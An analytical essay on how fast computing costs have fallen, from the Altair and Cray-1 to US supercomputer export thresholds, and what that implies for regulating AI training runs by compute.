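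Small firms began to buy microcomputers in large numbers around 1979, when they could get programs for ordinary office work. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a microcomputer, went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979 at about $100. It recalculated a whole table whenever the user changed a number, so an owner who couldn't program could use it for budgets and forecasts. Word processors such as WordStar and packaged accounting programs appeared at about the same time, and many more businesses bought microcomputers after IBM entered the market in 1981. VisiCalc needed a disk drive, a screen and more memory than the basic Apple II had, so the equipment to run it cost over $2,000.

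Small firms therefore waited about four years after they could afford the hardware before buying it in large numbers. They were partly waiting for cheaper machines, but the lack of software mattered at least as much. A forecast based only on hardware prices would have put business adoption several years too early.

### Headline prices for training

Published training costs for AI also leave out many expenses. Heim and Koessler's $7 million estimate includes chip rental, but a developer also pays for staff, data, smaller experiments and failed runs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it said training had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

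Suppose the full cost is k times the headline price, and both fall by a factor of r each year. A small actor must then wait an extra ln(k)/ln(r) years. For a factor of five, as with the Altair and BASIC, that adds 2.3 years if prices halve every year and 4.6 years if they halve every two years. The factor for AI could be quite different, and it depends on who is paying. A small developer that copies a published method can skip many of the experiments that led to it, much as an Altair owner did not have to write BASIC.

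The parts of the full cost may also fall at different rates. MITS cut the price of a 4K memory board by a quarter in nine months, while the prices of the printer and disk drives stayed the same. In AI, chip prices may fall every year while researchers' salaries do not. The full cost of developing a model would then fall more slowly than the price of the final training run.

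## How long minicomputers and supercomputers took to reach a personal budget

The Altair brought a computer within a hobbyist's budget, but universities and companies had owned machines of about that power for years. One can measure the wait by finding the first personal computer that matched an older machine's speed. The wait was about ten years for the small computers of the 1960s and between 13 and 26 years for the fastest computers of 1964, 1976 and 1997.

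### The IBM 1620 and the PDP-8

Ted Hoff, who proposed the 4004, had programmed an IBM 1620 at Stanford in the early 1960s. IBM introduced this small scientific computer around 1960 at a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. According to Faggin and colleagues, the 4004 as first planned would have added decimal numbers at 80 microseconds per digit, a speed "comparable" to the 1620's. The finished chip was slower, at about 106 microseconds per digit, based on the data sheet's figure of 850 microseconds for adding two eight-digit numbers.

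In this narrow sense, a $60 chip nearly caught up with a whole computer in about 11 years. But the 1620 was slow at addition even for its day, because it looked up each sum in a table in its memory. Its buyers also paid for much more than addition. The basic 1620 could store 20,000 decimal digits, while the Busicom calculator's 80 bytes of working memory could hold only 160 digits.

The PDP-8 is a better comparison because it and the Altair were at least programmable computers of the same general kind. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) launched the PDP-8 in 1965 at a price usually given as about $18,000, or roughly $190,000 in October 2026 dollars. It was an early minicomputer, small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or factory. Ten years later, MITS was selling the Altair kit for $439. The price had fallen 41-fold, or by a factor of 1.45 per year.

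That factor is too high, because the two machines were not equal. DEC's price included 4,096 words of 12-bit memory and a teletype, while the $439 kit had neither memory nor a terminal. The PDP-8 was also faster. It added a 12-bit number from memory in 3 microseconds. The Altair took 3.5 microseconds to add an 8-bit number and needed at least two such additions for a 12-bit number.

MITS's assembled BASIC system, with 8K of memory and a terminal, was much closer to what a PDP-8 buyer received. It cost $2,461, which lowers the factor to 1.22. Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over the decade, so the inflation-adjusted factors are 1.53 for the bare kit and 1.29 for the system. The system's factor is the more reliable guide to how the price of a working small computer changed.

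Neither the 1620 nor the PDP-8 was a frontier machine. DEC designed the PDP-8 to be small, and a far faster computer had appeared the year before.

### The CDC 6600

Scientists compare the speed of large computers with Linpack, a benchmark that times a machine while it solves n linear equations in n unknowns. Each run counts as 2n³/3 + 2n² floating-point operations, or about 687,000 for 100 equations, and dividing this count by the run time gives the speed in FLOP per second. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists results for both supercomputers and home computers, and a later edition (Dongarra, 2001) extends the list.

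Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600 was the fastest computer in the world when it appeared in 1964. It reached 0.48 million FLOP per second on the 100-equation problem. In the 1993 tables, a personal computer (PC) with Intel's 386 processor running at 33 megahertz reaches only 0.27 million, and Apple's expensive Macintosh IIfx reaches about 0.4 million. PCs with Intel's next processor, the 486, reach 1.1 to 1.4 million, also at 33 megahertz. Personal computers had therefore overtaken the 6600 by March 1993 at the latest.

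Dongarra does not give launch dates or prices for these PCs, but other evidence narrows the date. In September 1990, NeXT announced the NeXTstation at $4,995. It used the same type of processor as the larger 1990 NeXTcube, which scored 1.4 million. If $5,000 is the limit for a personal machine, the frontier lag of the 6600 was 26 years. PCs with a 486 fell below that price about a year later.

Differences between compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, make the speeds uncertain but hardly change the date. The 6600 scored 0.36 million with an older compiler. Two results for 66-megahertz 486 PCs differ more than fourfold, at 0.56 and 2.4 million, but both are faster than the 6600. The newer machines' arithmetic was also at least as exact, since the benchmark uses 64-bit numbers on a PC and the 6600 worked with 60-bit ones. The NeXTstation came with eight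 megabytes of main memory, while the 6600 had at most about one.

The budget matters more. In October 2026 dollars, $5,000 in 1990 is about $13,000, well above the hobbyist's $2,500 and well below the small firm's $50,000. A small firm could have matched the 6600 by 1989, when Sun Microsystems introduced its SPARCstation 1, which also scored 1.4 million, at about $9,000. Computing was getting about 2.1 times cheaper each year then, so a hobbyist would have waited at least two years longer than the buyer of a NeXTstation.

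### The Cray-1

The Cray-1 of 1976 shows how much the answer can depend on the benchmark. It was a vector computer, so it could apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and it worked best when the lists were long. Its theoretical peak was 160 million FLOP per second. The Cray-1S was a later version with the same clock speed, and it reached only 12 million when solving 100 equations in a 1983 run. A newer compiler raised that to 27 million on the same hardware. With 1,000 equations and a program tuned to the machine, it reached 110 million.

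Dongarra records 12 million floating-point operations per second for a Gateway PC with a 100-megahertz Pentium, which Intel introduced in 1994. A PC with Intel's 200-megahertz Pentium Pro, available from around the start of 1996, scored between 38 and 62 million. On the small problem, PCs therefore took 18 years to match the speed achieved with the older compiler and about 20 to match the speed achieved with the newer one.

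The small problem favours the PC, because it leaves most of the Cray's power unused. The tables have no tuned result for the Pentium Pro on 1,000 equations, but they have one for a related processor, the 450-megahertz Pentium II Xeon of 1998. It reached 295 million floating-point operations per second, 66 percent of its theoretical peak. At the same percentage, a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro would have reached about 130 million and beaten the Cray in 1996. If that estimate is too high, the Xeon still beat the Cray in 1998. The lag on the 1,000-equation problem, which suited the Cray, was therefore 20 to 22 years.

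Memory was a tighter constraint here than for the 6600. A 1,000-by-1,000 table of 64-bit numbers takes up eight megabytes, which is about as much memory as many PCs had in 1994, so an owner might have needed to buy more to run the larger problem.

### ASCI Red

In 1997, ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, topped the list of the world's fastest computers. It ran Linpack at about 1.07 trillion FLOP per second. Its frontier lag is harder to measure because graphics cards, rather than ordinary processors, brought that speed to home computers, and their makers usually advertised theoretical peaks instead of Linpack results.

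Linpack requires 64-bit numbers. Two of AMD's Radeon HD 5970 cards had a combined 64-bit peak of 1.86 trillion FLOP per second. They went on sale in November 2009 at about $600 each, so a PC with two of them cost well under $5,000, but it may not have been able to sustain 1.07 trillion on Linpack. Two of Nvidia's GTX Titan cards, at $1,000 each in early 2013, had a combined 64-bit peak of at least 2.6 trillion, a much safer margin. The lag was therefore between 13 and 16 years.

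The wait was shorter, at 11 years, for someone who needed only 32-bit precision. In June 2008 AMD sold a $199 card with a peak of a trillion FLOP per second at that precision. Someone who also needed ASCI Red's memory had to wait longer. ASCI Red had several hundred gigabytes, while a well-equipped home computer of 2013 had a few tens. By then a hobbyist could match ASCI Red's speed on problems that fitted into the PC's memory, but could not run the largest problems that Sandia had run on ASCI Red.

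The table below adds the prices. The supercomputer prices are those commonly quoted in histories, and they vary with the equipment included. The annual cost factor assumes a final price of $5,000 and is not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Approximate price | First personal match | Frontier lag | Annual cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600, 1964 | $2.4 million to $10 million | 1990 | 26 years | 1.27 to 1.34 |
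| Cray-1, 1976 | $8 million | 1994 to 1998 | 18 to 22 years | 1.40 to 1.51 |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | $50 million | 2010 to 2013 | 13 to 16 years | 1.78 to 2.03 |

Uncertainty in the prices has little effect on these factors because the formula uses the logarithm of the price. A fourfold range in the 6600's price changes its factor by only 0.07, much less than the differences between the rows. The lag shortened by at least ten years between the first machine and the last, even though the last cost at least five times as much.

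### Bell's computer classes

Gordon Bell, an engineer who designed several of DEC's computers, offered an explanation for why small computers became cheap while the largest did not. According to All About Circuits, he first stated it publicly in 1970, when DEC released the PDP-11 minicomputer. Bell (2008) sets it out in full in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*. A computer class is a group of machines in one price range that share a programming environment, a type of network and a user interface. Bell wrote in an earlier draft (2007) that a new class forms "roughly each decade".

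Designers can use better components in three ways. They can make an established class of computer faster at the same price, build the largest computer that anyone will pay for, or build a "minimal" computer, which is smaller and cheaper than any existing class. Bell estimates that the number of components on a chip rises about a hundredfold per decade, so a designer content with the performance of ten years ago needs only a small fraction of a modern chip.

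DEC went in more than one of these directions. The PDP-8 was a minimal computer by the standards of 1965. The PDP-11/20, which followed around 1970, cost about $10,800, according to The Chip Letter. The price fell by a factor of only 1.11 a year over the five years between the two machines, because DEC used much of the improvement in components to build a more capable 16-bit machine.

A minimal class of computer emerged between 1971 and 1975. The 4004 was cheap because Intel had designed it to do little, and the 8008, the 8080 and the Altair then made the class more powerful. Bell describes the microprocessor as starting at the bottom in a calculator and moving up into "more powerful, more expensive classes", such as home computers and engineers' workstations. The Altair did not compete with supercomputers such as the CDC 6600 or the Cray-1. In 1975, a hobbyist still could not afford any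 machine that had been at the frontier in the previous ten years.

Bell's law is only a rough guide to when new classes of computers appear. By Bell's own account, home computers, the IBM PC and workstations all appeared within a few years around 1980. One could also choose the starting dates of classes to make the gaps look more regular than they were. The distinction between the three directions is more useful than the ten-year interval and does not depend on that interval.

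The lag later shortened partly because supercomputers and home computers came to use the same technology. Until the 1980s, supercomputers used fast, specialised circuits that improved more slowly than microprocessors did. In the early 1980s, engineers began calling the microprocessor a "killer micro" because they expected it to overtake those circuits. From the mid-1990s, supercomputer builders increasingly connected large numbers of microprocessors instead, so the most powerful computers differed from home computers mainly in how many microprocessors they had.

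ASCI Red was an early example. It contained about 9,200 Pentium Pro processors, the type of chip that had brought a Cray-1's speed to the PC. At $50 million, each processor with its share of the memory and network cost around $5,400, not far from the price of a good PC. If a frontier machine is equivalent to N personal computers, N takes the place of the price ratio in the waiting-time formula, and the lag is

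ln(N) / ln(r)

With N at 9,200 and r at 1.84, the average rate after 1995 in the long-run series below, the result is 15 years, within the range of 13 to 16 years estimated from the graphics cards. The lag for a machine built this way depends on how many processors the richest buyer can afford. Doubling N adds 1.1 years at that rate. The lag for AI developers depends on the same thing, and their spending on training has been growing.

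The calculation leaves out the cost of making the processors work together. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compares IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, with a 2004 Dell PC. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed. Two years of falling prices would account for a factor of 3.4, so the premium for a supercomputer over a PC at the same date was roughly tenfold. Part of that premium paid for the network, which thousands of PCs would have needed to solve one large problem quickly.

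### Long-run series of the cost of computation

Each of the comparisons so far depends on one or two machines. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the computers of 2006. He added the annual cost of owning each machine to an estimate of its running cost, and measured performance in standard computations per second. He fitted a line to the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted cost, allowing its slope to change every ten years after 1945.

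The study reports its results as logarithmic rates, so a rate of 36.3 percent a year means the cost falls by a factor of e^0.363, or 1.44, each year. The table converts all the rates this way.

| Period | Logarithmic decline per year | Annual cost factor r | Years to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 percent | 1.57 | 15 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 percent | 1.53 | 16 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 percent | 1.44 | 19 |
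| 1975–1985 | 21.6 percent | 1.24 | 32 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 percent | 2.10 | 9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 percent | 1.84 | 11 |

The cost of computation fell more slowly in the decade that produced the 4004 and the Altair than in the two decades before, and more slowly still in the next decade. It began to fall rapidly only after 1985, about ten years after the Altair, when cheap microprocessors were taking over the work of larger machines.

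Nordhaus's factor of 1.44 for 1965–1975 is adjusted for inflation, but the factor of 1.45 between the PDP-8 and the bare Altair kit is not, so their close agreement is a coincidence. After adjusting for inflation, the factor from the PDP-8 to the Altair is 1.53 for the kit and 1.29 for the complete system, and Nordhaus's estimate lies between these two values.

The rate and timing of the slow period are less clear. The study's text gives the 22 percent rate for the 1970s, but its regression places it between 1975 and 1985. Comparing the median machine of each decade gives a decline of 31 percent a year from the 1960s to the 1970s and 29 percent a year from the 1970s to the 1980s. The acceleration after 1985 is clearly statistically significant, but the slowdown after 1975 narrowly misses the usual threshold.

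Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Changes in the data may account for some of it. The main measure of performance changes in the 1970s, from a formula based on a machine's specifications to instruction counts and then benchmark tests. The mix of machines changes too. The median computer of the 1980s had half as much memory as that of the 1970s, presumably because the sample by then included many small personal computers. But even if the true rate for 1975–1985 was as high as in the decade before, the 1970s would still look ordinary.

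Nordhaus's rates also provide a check on the supercomputer lags. Compounded from 1964 to 1990, they imply that the real cost of computation fell about 20,000-fold. From the CDC 6600 to the NeXTstation, it fell 6,000- to 24,000-fold after adjusting for inflation and the NeXTstation's higher speed, depending on the price assumed for the 6600. From 1976 to 1995, the rates imply a fall of about 12,000-fold, while comparing the Cray-1 with a $5,000 PC gives about 4,000-fold. That threefold difference amounts to only 18 months of progress at the post-1985 rate.

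Official price indexes show a much slower fall. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's index for computers fell in real terms by a factor of about 1.2 a year, while Nordhaus's measure fell by a factor of 1.66 a year over almost the same period. A thousandfold fall takes about 35 years at the first rate and under 14 at the second. One reason for the gap is that the price of a whole system falls more slowly than the price of its chips, as it did for the Altair. In late 2005, the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 price of a Dell PC. Nordhaus's measure is more suitable for training compute, which counts operations, but it is too optimistic for a buyer who needs a complete working system.

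Other work broadly supports the later part of the series. *Trends in the cost of computing*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws on a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study and reports a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. That is a factor of 1.78 a year, the same as the average of the 2007 rates over those two decades. Since both figures come from Nordhaus, the match shows only that his revision did not change the trend. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record with newer types of chip and rented cloud computing. It finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

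Progress since the last supercomputer Nordhaus discusses shows the slowdown. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest machine in November 2006, had 131,072 processors and ran at 281 trillion FLOP per second. Nordhaus estimated that it was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best PC in the study. If PCs had kept improving by a factor of 1.84 a year, one would have matched it in about 2024.

No machine on a personal budget has yet matched Blue Gene/L's speed with 64-bit numbers, which some scientists need. Nvidia's Titan V, a $3,000 card from 2017 that was unusually fast at 64-bit arithmetic, peaked at about 7 trillion FLOP per second, and the company's later gaming cards are slower at that precision. With 16-bit numbers, the match came early, because chip makers had concentrated on the less exact arithmetic that graphics and AI can use. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which cost $1,599 in 2022, has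 a 16-bit peak of about 330 trillion FLOP per second. AI training rarely needs 64-bit numbers, so Blue Gene/L's speed took about 16 years to reach a personal budget for that use.

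## How US export controls on computers followed falling prices

Since the 1940s, the United States has restricted exports of civilian technology that also has military uses, including computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts that until the mid-1980s almost every computer sale to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. By then, factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and no government could track them all. In January 1985 the department lifted controls on simple machines such as IBM's PC-XT and concentrated on the fastest ones. It then had to define "supercomputer" and keep revising the definition as ordinary computers became faster.

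In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named models. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a general threshold of 160 million FLOP per second, the peak speed of the 1976 Cray-1. In 1991 the two governments settled on a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

MTOPS is a measure of speed, like FLOP per second. Officials calculated it from a machine's specifications, without running any program. The formula counted both whole-number and floating-point operations and adjusted for the length of the numbers, so officials could rate desktop computers and supercomputers on one scale. Goodman and colleagues treat one MTOPS as roughly a million FLOP per second.

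### The thresholds from 1991 to 2006

In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost none to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where US officials saw a risk that computers would end up in weapons programmes.

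The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to tier 3. For years before 1996, it shows the general definition of a supercomputer instead. Most of the later figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's report to Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The reasons for the changes in 2000 come from *Export Controls* (2000) by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office. The last row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

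| Announced | Threshold | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers could help other countries develop nuclear weapons and missiles |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | To promote exports; the administration had wanted 2,000 |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Slower machines were becoming too common to control, and controls should match the risk in each country |
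| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control existed; President Clinton favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors were coming onto the market |
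| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | MTOPS did not separate specialised supercomputers from groups of ordinary processors |

The Commerce Department published the 195 MTOPS rule in February 1992, and the 190,000 MTOPS limit took effect in March 2002. The threshold rose 974-fold in ten years, or by a factor of 1.98 a year. Nordhaus's rates imply that the real cost of computation fell about 700-fold over the same period. The threshold kept pace with falling prices and was about seven months ahead of them by March 2002.

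The civilian limit rose unevenly, by a factor of 1.2 a year between January 1996 and July 1999 and then by a factor of 3 a year until January 2002. Goodman and colleagues had complained of this pattern in 1995, writing that officials put off reviews until manufacturers had built up enough pressure. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it, and the government raised it a year later.

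The 2006 unit counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it has vector processors, like the Cray-1, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was therefore 0.83 trillion FLOP per second for vector machines and 2.5 trillion for machines with ordinary processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that MTOPS had overstated the scientific speed of ordinary processors by up to a factor of two. On that basis, the limit for machines with ordinary processors rose between 13-fold and 26-fold in four years, or by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year, so changing the unit did not slow the increase.

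### The lower and upper bounds

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the 1995 study to find a limit they could defend. Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for controls to make sense: some important military problems must require powerful computers, some hostile countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and governments and manufacturers must be able to keep track of the machines.

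The third condition sets a lower bound, because a limit is pointless if it is below the speed of computers that a hostile country can build or easily obtain despite the controls. By 1995, US workstations and servers were faster than almost anything that Russia, China or India had built, so the bound depended on the US machines. Goodman and colleagues judged how hard a model was to control by its size, age and price, the number sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and whether owners could upgrade it themselves. For a few hundred thousand dollars, a buyer could get a small server well under the limit and later fill it with processors without telling the manufacturer. The researchers assumed that such models became uncontrollable two years after launch.

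Military uses set an upper bound on the export limit. Goodman and colleagues asked specialists for the slowest computer that could usefully do each military job. If the limit is higher than that, a hostile country can buy a suitable machine without a licence. Jobs below the lower bound do not count towards this bound, because controls can no longer prevent them. For example, engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 1995 much faster machines were too common to control.

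For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. The first large group of military applications above it, including radar imaging and the design of underwater sensors, began at about 7,000. A second group, including military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts, began at about 10,000. A limit anywhere between 4,200 and 7,000 would therefore have met all three conditions.

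That range was closing quickly. The study expected the lower bound to reach 4,800 in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. These figures imply average growth of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, uncontrollable machines would reach the first group of applications after

ln(7,000/4,200) / ln(1.35) = 1.7 years

and the second group after 2.9 years, in mid-1998. Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

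The government chose 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, the highest value in the range. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the lower bound, and officials could not explain that choice to GAO's auditors (*Export Controls*, 1998). A low limit could still prompt officials to look more closely at a sale. But if the study was right about what was controllable, officials could not rely on the limit to keep a determined buyer from getting a 4,000 MTOPS machine.

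GAO doubted that machines of this speed were uncontrollable and found no empirical evidence for it in the study. Company estimates of how many units could be sold before the maker lost track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study did not calculate what tracking would cost or establish which countries could use the machines for weapons. GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because US companies dominated the market and the main foreign makers faced similar controls.

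That last finding does not refute the study, which mainly concerned US machines that dealers and second-hand buyers might pass on. But the 4,200 figure was an informed judgement rather than a measurement. If machines became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, the lower bound would have reached 7,600 by 1996, the year the new limits took effect.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), published by CISAC, their research centre at Stanford. They concluded that controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that controls could seriously delay.

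### The Power Mac G4

Congress had made the limits harder to change. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Departments then had ten days to object, and if one did, the exporter needed a licence. To raise this threshold, the president had to send Congress a report and wait six months.

President Clinton sent such a report in late July 1999, proposing 6,500 MTOPS. On 31 August, before the wait ended, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. According to TechJunkie, the 450-megahertz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS. If the rating scales with clock speed, the 400-megahertz entry model would be about 2,470, also above the limit. Carleton University's *Apple Power Mac G4* gives the launch price as $1,599, or about $3,200 in October 2026 dollars. For a few months, a computer priced slightly above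 the hobbyist's budget met the legal definition of a high-performance computer.

Apple turned this into a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the G4. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Steve Jobs announced the government had classed the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. The rule was milder for most of those countries. Apple had to give notice of a sale to tier 3 and needed a licence only if a department objected or the buyer raised particular concerns. The 6,500 MTOPS level took effect early in 2000 and freed the G4 from the requirement.

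The 2,000 MTOPS level was about three and a half years old when Apple's desktop passed it. Officials had already decided to raise it, so most of the embarrassment came from the six-month waiting period. If computers double in speed every year, they become 1.4 times as fast in six months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. By 2004, most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so many exceeded even the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers.

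### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also get the speed of a supercomputer without buying a controlled machine, by linking many small computers into a cluster and dividing a calculation among them. Raising the limit could not solve this problem. According to GAO's 2000 report, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999, two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. GAO called controls on individual machines "ineffective" for this reason, and analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created a false sense of security.

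Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 and decided not to base the lower bound on them. They accepted that nobody could control a cluster, since its parts were ordinary computers, standard network equipment and free software. But the networks were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections in how much data they carried and how long each message took. Clusters worked well for tasks such as image analysis, where each computer could work alone for long periods, but badly for problems such as weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange results.

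Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. Without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS therefore could not replace a supercomputer with the same rating for every purpose. This weakens GAO's argument but does not refute it, because networks were improving and some military work was easy to split across machines.

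Experts disagreed about what to do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, preferred to control specialised software. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, thought no measure of hardware could work and proposed abolishing the controls. Others defended MTOPS as an imperfect standard that everyone understood. GAO asked for an expert panel to compare the options. The Commerce and Defense Departments declined, saying they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of those studies when it asked.

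GAO also criticised the government for loosening the controls without proper justification. The law required the president to report on every military use of the newly decontrolled computers, but the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known applications. GAO made similar complaints about the increase in 2002 and the new unit in 2006. Although GAO considered the controls ineffective, it objected that officials were relaxing them to follow the market without working out what hostile countries could do with the computers.

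In its 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted much of the argument about clusters. It set the new limit partly because China had already built clusters from ordinary parts, and some of these clusters ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The lower weight for ordinary processors let exporters sell larger systems built from them, while controls remained on vector machines and other specialised supercomputers.

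### What the controls achieved

The best evidence in favour of the controls comes from the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, ran at 94 million FLOP per second, less than the peak speed of a Cray-1 built a decade earlier. The weakness of the Soviet electronics industry also contributed to that gap, but the controls prevented Soviet laboratories from closing it by buying Western supercomputers.

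Controls could also encourage a country to build its own machines. India bought a Cray for its weather service in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the safeguards and the price, Indian engineers built the Param 8600 from commercially available processors. It appeared in 1992 with a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP per second. India later exported Param systems to Russia, Germany and other countries.

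The benefits of the controls are harder to find after the Cold War. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme more than others, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because China had test data to put into its simulations. A country designing its first simple weapon could manage with personal computers. Controls could therefore still slow an advanced programme but do little to slow a new one.

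Enforcement was patchy too. GAO reported that exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory after the 1996 changes, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. US inspectors could check where a computer was but not how its owner used it, and China did not allow such checks until 1998. In January 2002 the US had a backlog of about 700 inspections, although some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need one.

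Manufacturers argued that the controls lost them sales and therefore money for research. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997, which suggests that the 1996 changes removed most of the paperwork. In 2004, only about 3 percent of US exports of computers and components went to China. That figure doesn't measure how much the companies would have sold without controls, but it gives little support to the claim that the industry depended on sales to China.

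### Regulating a machine and regulating a training run

A buyer can stay under an MTOPS export limit by purchasing a hundred slower machines, because the limit applies to the speed of each one. Dividing the work among small machines does not help a developer stay under a training threshold, which counts total operations, although the developer may still try to hide part of a run or report it inaccurately.

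The regulator also has to act at a different time from export officials, who could intervene when a manufacturer shipped a computer but had little control over it afterwards. Nothing has to cross a border when a developer starts a training run on chips it already owns or rents. If hundreds or thousands of developers could afford large runs, the regulator would have too many to track, which is the problem computer makers had described to Goodman and colleagues.

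The government can keep a foreign buyer from getting a computer by refusing an export licence, whereas the training threshold in the EU's AI Act places duties on the developer. Setting that threshold too low creates unnecessary work but does not by itself ban a model.

The lower and upper bounds still apply, with one important change. Goodman and colleagues noted that a fixed military problem needs less computing over time as programmers find better methods, but they treated this as a slow drift. In AI the upper bound can fall quickly while cheaper hardware raises the lower one. If the upper bound U falls by a factor of a each year and the lower bound L rises by a factor of h, the range between them closes after

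ln(U/L) / (ln(a) + ln(h)) years.

With the 1995 figures and no improvement in methods, the range would have closed in 1.7 years, as calculated above. If better methods had also halved the required computing power every year, as Heim assumed for AI, it would have closed in six months.

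## The falling cost of training a model of fixed ability

Heim assumed that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, and that the price of an operation halves every two years. One can test both assumptions on abilities that developers have later reproduced, much as one can date the first personal computer to match the CDC 6600. On this evidence, the computing power needed seems to have fallen faster than Heim assumed for large models, and the price of an operation slightly more slowly than he assumed.

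### Four models and their later copies

The table compares the cost of training a model with the cost of matching its ability later. These costs cover chip rental for the final training run, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the GPT-4 figure includes.

| Ability | Earlier cost | Later cost | Annual cost factor r | Years to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures with 93 percent accuracy | over $1,000, 2017 | $5, 2021 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
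| GPT-2 | $43,000, February 2019 | $48, March 2026 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3 | at least $4.6 million, 2020 | about $460,000, 2022 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | about $100 million, March 2023 | $5.6 million (DeepSeek-V3), December 2024 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

All four costs fell faster than the price of a computer that could run BASIC, which fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 1975 and 1977.

The ImageNet case is the easiest to explain. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better image-recognition methods halved the operations needed for 93 percent accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of 1.41 × 2.52, or about 3.6, each year, and by a factor of about 160 over the four years. The cost actually fell about 200-fold. The nine-month figure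 is too uncertain to justify so close a match. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 4 to 25 months, so better methods alone could have reduced the operations needed by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 8 a year.

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in February 2019, has the longest record. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reconstructs the cost of the original run from public sources as about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. On 29 January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests of language models. The run took 3.04 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which rented for about $24 an hour in total. It cost $73, about 1/590 of the original cost.

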